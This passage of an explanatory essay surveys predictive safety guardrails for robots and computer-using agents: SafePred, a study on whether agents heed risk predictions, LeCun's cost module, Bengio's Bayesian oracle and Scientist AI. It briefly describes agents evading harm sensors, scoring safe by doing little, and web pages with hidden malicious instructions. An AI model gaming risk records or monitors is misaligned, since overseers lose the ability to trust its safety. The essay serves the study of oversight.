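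The filter that Agrawal and colleagues built would let a user add the spill at run time by supplying a picture of one, but the user would have to think of it first. An alarm for unfamiliar situations might catch some harms that nobody listed. It probably wouldn't catch the spill if the robot had often turned sharply with a full pan, because the world model would then predict the turn well.

### Getting the warning in time

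A planner calculates the cost of each plan in advance, so an overseer can in principle see the danger before the robot acts. A safety value can also turn negative well before anything visibly goes wrong.

People react too slowly to approve every action of a fast robot. Cao and Bansal's robot arm, for example, worked at 15 actions a second. For such robots, a person can realistically set limits beforehand and study the log afterwards, while an automatic filter handles actions as the robot runs. A person can do more when the action can wait, as with a command that deletes files. A policy trained in imagination gives no warning unless an engineer adds a separate check.

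### What a person needs beside the number

"Collision risk: 4 per cent" is hard to act on without more information. Suppose the soup robot now has an output head that predicts spills and five versions of its world model.

| Plan | Collision | Spill | Likeliest time of harm | Spill risk across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp turn past the chair | 1% | 30% | 2 s | 5–60% |
| Slow turn past the chair | 4% | 2% | 3 s | 1–4% |
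| Wait until somebody moves the chair | 0% | 0% | none | 0–1% |

A single total for all predicted harms would not show which harm is likely, and an overseer may tolerate a bump against a chair but not a burn. The predicted time of the harm also matters because it determines whether anyone can still intervene. A safety critic's discounted score combines the harm's timing with its probability, so a display would have to show them separately.

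An overseer can use the range of predictions across models to decide how to respond to a high predicted risk. If all five models predict a spill risk near 30 per cent, the robot needs another plan. If their predictions range from 5 to 60 per cent, it may also need more data.

The overseer can tell from the rejected plans whether a risk is avoidable. Accepting a 4 per cent chance of a collision is hard to defend if the robot could safely wait, but may be reasonable if waiting would leave a pan burning on the stove. Because of the optimizer's curse, the overseer should trust the risk estimate for the chosen plan less than the estimates for the rejected ones.

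The main objection to this kind of display is that it doesn't scale. A person can compare two harms across three plans, but not 40 harms across 500 plans. Somebody must then choose which rows to show, and may leave out a harm that a head predicted. A readable label such as "Spill: 30 per cent" also doesn't give the reason for the estimate.

### Predicting the consequences of computer actions

Agents that operate a computer for somebody can pause before an action and can express their predictions in sentences. They can also cause delayed harm. For example, an agent might get a project running by changing the Python version that other programs on the computer depend on. Those programs then break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the operating system. A check limited to whether the command looks safe now would probably allow the change.

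*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for such cases that uses a large language model as the world model. Before each action, the model receives the task, the current plan, the proposed action, a text description of the screen, up to seven earlier steps and written safety policies. It then predicts the next screen and the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle the agent can't undo. It also lists the policies the action would violate and explains why. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

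On OS-Harm, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies from 87 to 99 per cent, and the share it completed from 22 to 35 per cent. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden malicious instructions, compliance rose from 55 to 98 per cent. A guardrail that judged only the current step reached 93 per cent compliance on both benchmarks.

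The evidence on delayed harm is much thinner. The percentages imply that OS-Harm had 44 tasks with long-term risks and that the agent complied on 41 of them without a guardrail. With SafePred, it complied on all 44, a gain of three. With a general safety prompt, it also complied on all 44 but completed only one. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35 per cent, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks. Its other results imply a rate of 25 per cent on the 44 tasks, compared with 23 per cent without a guardrail.

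Chen and colleagues also tested SafePred on individual actions. It had an accuracy of 90.6 per cent and a false alarm rate of 4.5 per cent, but they give no miss rate. At those rates, it would have missed just over half of the unsafe actions if 10 per cent of all actions were unsafe, or about a fifth if 30 per cent were.

### Whether the choice depends on the prediction

A planner with a hard cost limit best supports this premise, because anyone can change the predicted cost and see whether the planner's choice changes. *Towards Safe World Models* proposes a similar test for errors in a world model, counting an error as critical to a decision if it changes which plans are allowed, how they rank or which one the agent selects.

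In other designs, the predicted cost has less influence on the chosen action. If an engineer adds a cost display to a policy trained in imagination, the policy doesn't use the displayed number to choose its actions. With some of Hydra-MDP's best-performing weights, a near-certain collision lowers a trajectory's score only slightly.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this premise on language-model agents. In one condition the agents had no predictions, in another they could request one, and in a third a predictor checked proposed actions and could block them. The tests used four language models on digital office work and simulated household tasks.

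When predictions were optional, agents doing office work requested a prediction in 25 to 47 per cent of runs. They then changed their action about nine times in ten, but the change improved safety in at most 20 per cent of the cases assessed. Blocking improved the safety score of all four models on office work, but on household tasks it raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe for only one model and lowered it for the other three. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens (units of text that a model processes) on office work and three times as many on household tasks.

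Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the blocking predictor's output, using the model Qwen3.5-27B on office work. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in an isolated copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

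The safety score subtracts penalties for breaking rules, so an agent that does very little scores well. This probably explains the result with inverted predictions. A better safety score is therefore weak evidence that an agent responded to the content of its warnings. The content did affect task completion, since replacing it with irrelevant text lowered completion by more than ten points. Even accurate results from the isolated copy did not prevent all later violations, because a safe step can lead to a situation where the agent takes an unsafe one.

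The predictions were less reliable for later steps. Several models detected far fewer of the risky actions after the first step, even when their overall accuracy was stable.

Some language models noticed a risk when they had no predictor, but when they had one, they used its predictions mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. In one run, a forecast of zero risk led the agent to go ahead without checking further. The experiment did not test human overseers, but they could make the same mistake when a display reads 0.

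### Proposals for more general AI

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed an architecture for autonomous AI with a world model and a cost module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. Designers fix it in advance, and training cannot change it. A trainable critic predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, much as a safety critic does.

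Because training cannot change the intrinsic cost, the agent can't learn to ignore it. But the designers must write a fixed function that recognises every harm they care about, so the spilled soup is as much a problem here as for the kitchen robot. The module also outputs a single number that includes costs such as wasted energy, so an overseer could not tell from it whether the agent expected to waste power or break a rule.

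*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a system can limit the chance of harm when it doesn't know which theory of the world is true. The proposed guardrail ranks theories by their probability given the data and keeps each theory whose probability is at least $\alpha$ (say, 0.05) times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts.

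| Theory | Probability of theory | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | Yes |
| B | 30% | 2% | Yes |
| C | 8% | 40% | Yes |
| D | 2% | 90% | No |

The average prediction is 6.2 per cent, but the guardrail uses 40 per cent. Like LAMBDA, it relies on the most pessimistic estimate, but it first discards theories that the data make implausible. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate, provided that

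$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data.

That condition is hard to meet. One test of the guardrail used a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. For 95 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.00005, but the guardrail rejected almost every action as $\alpha$ approached 0. At intermediate values it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, so the useful values of $\alpha$ were probably too large for the guarantee to apply.

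The method also needs data about harm, and those data can be misleading. A theory that predicts spills and a theory that predicts recorded spills fit the data equally well while the sensor works. If the sensor fails, the theory about recordings fits better, and an agent could then appear safe by spilling where the sensor can't detect it. The paper partly addresses this by keeping both theories under consideration and treating tampering with the record as a harm, so that the system tries to avoid the first instance of tampering. It leaves six problems open, including how to limit excessive caution and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a learned risk estimate.

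*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions with probabilities but have no goals of its own and no memory between questions. As a guardrail, it would allow for uncertainty about what counts as harm by considering the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. It would estimate the chance that an action violates at least one of them and block the action if that chance is too high.

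This could help in the soup example. The rule "do not hurt anyone" might mean only that the robot must not strike people, or that it must not cause any injury. Under the broader interpretation, the guardrail would block the sharp turn even though nobody had listed spills. It would still have to predict the spill, and it would block more harmless actions as it considered more interpretations. According to the paper, the system's theories should be readable, but its answers to particular questions will often remain uninterpretable. The paper also does not settle whether such a guardrail would work against a powerful agent that hides its goals.

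SafePred is a working prototype, and Bengio and colleagues have tested their bounds only in the small game. The Scientist AI paper suggests adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term. SafePred resembles that version, although it doesn't weigh different interpretations of a rule. The long-term plan is to train a full system from scratch, and Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 to build it. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had produced a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor and block other models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to the AI's development. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the work as still under way.
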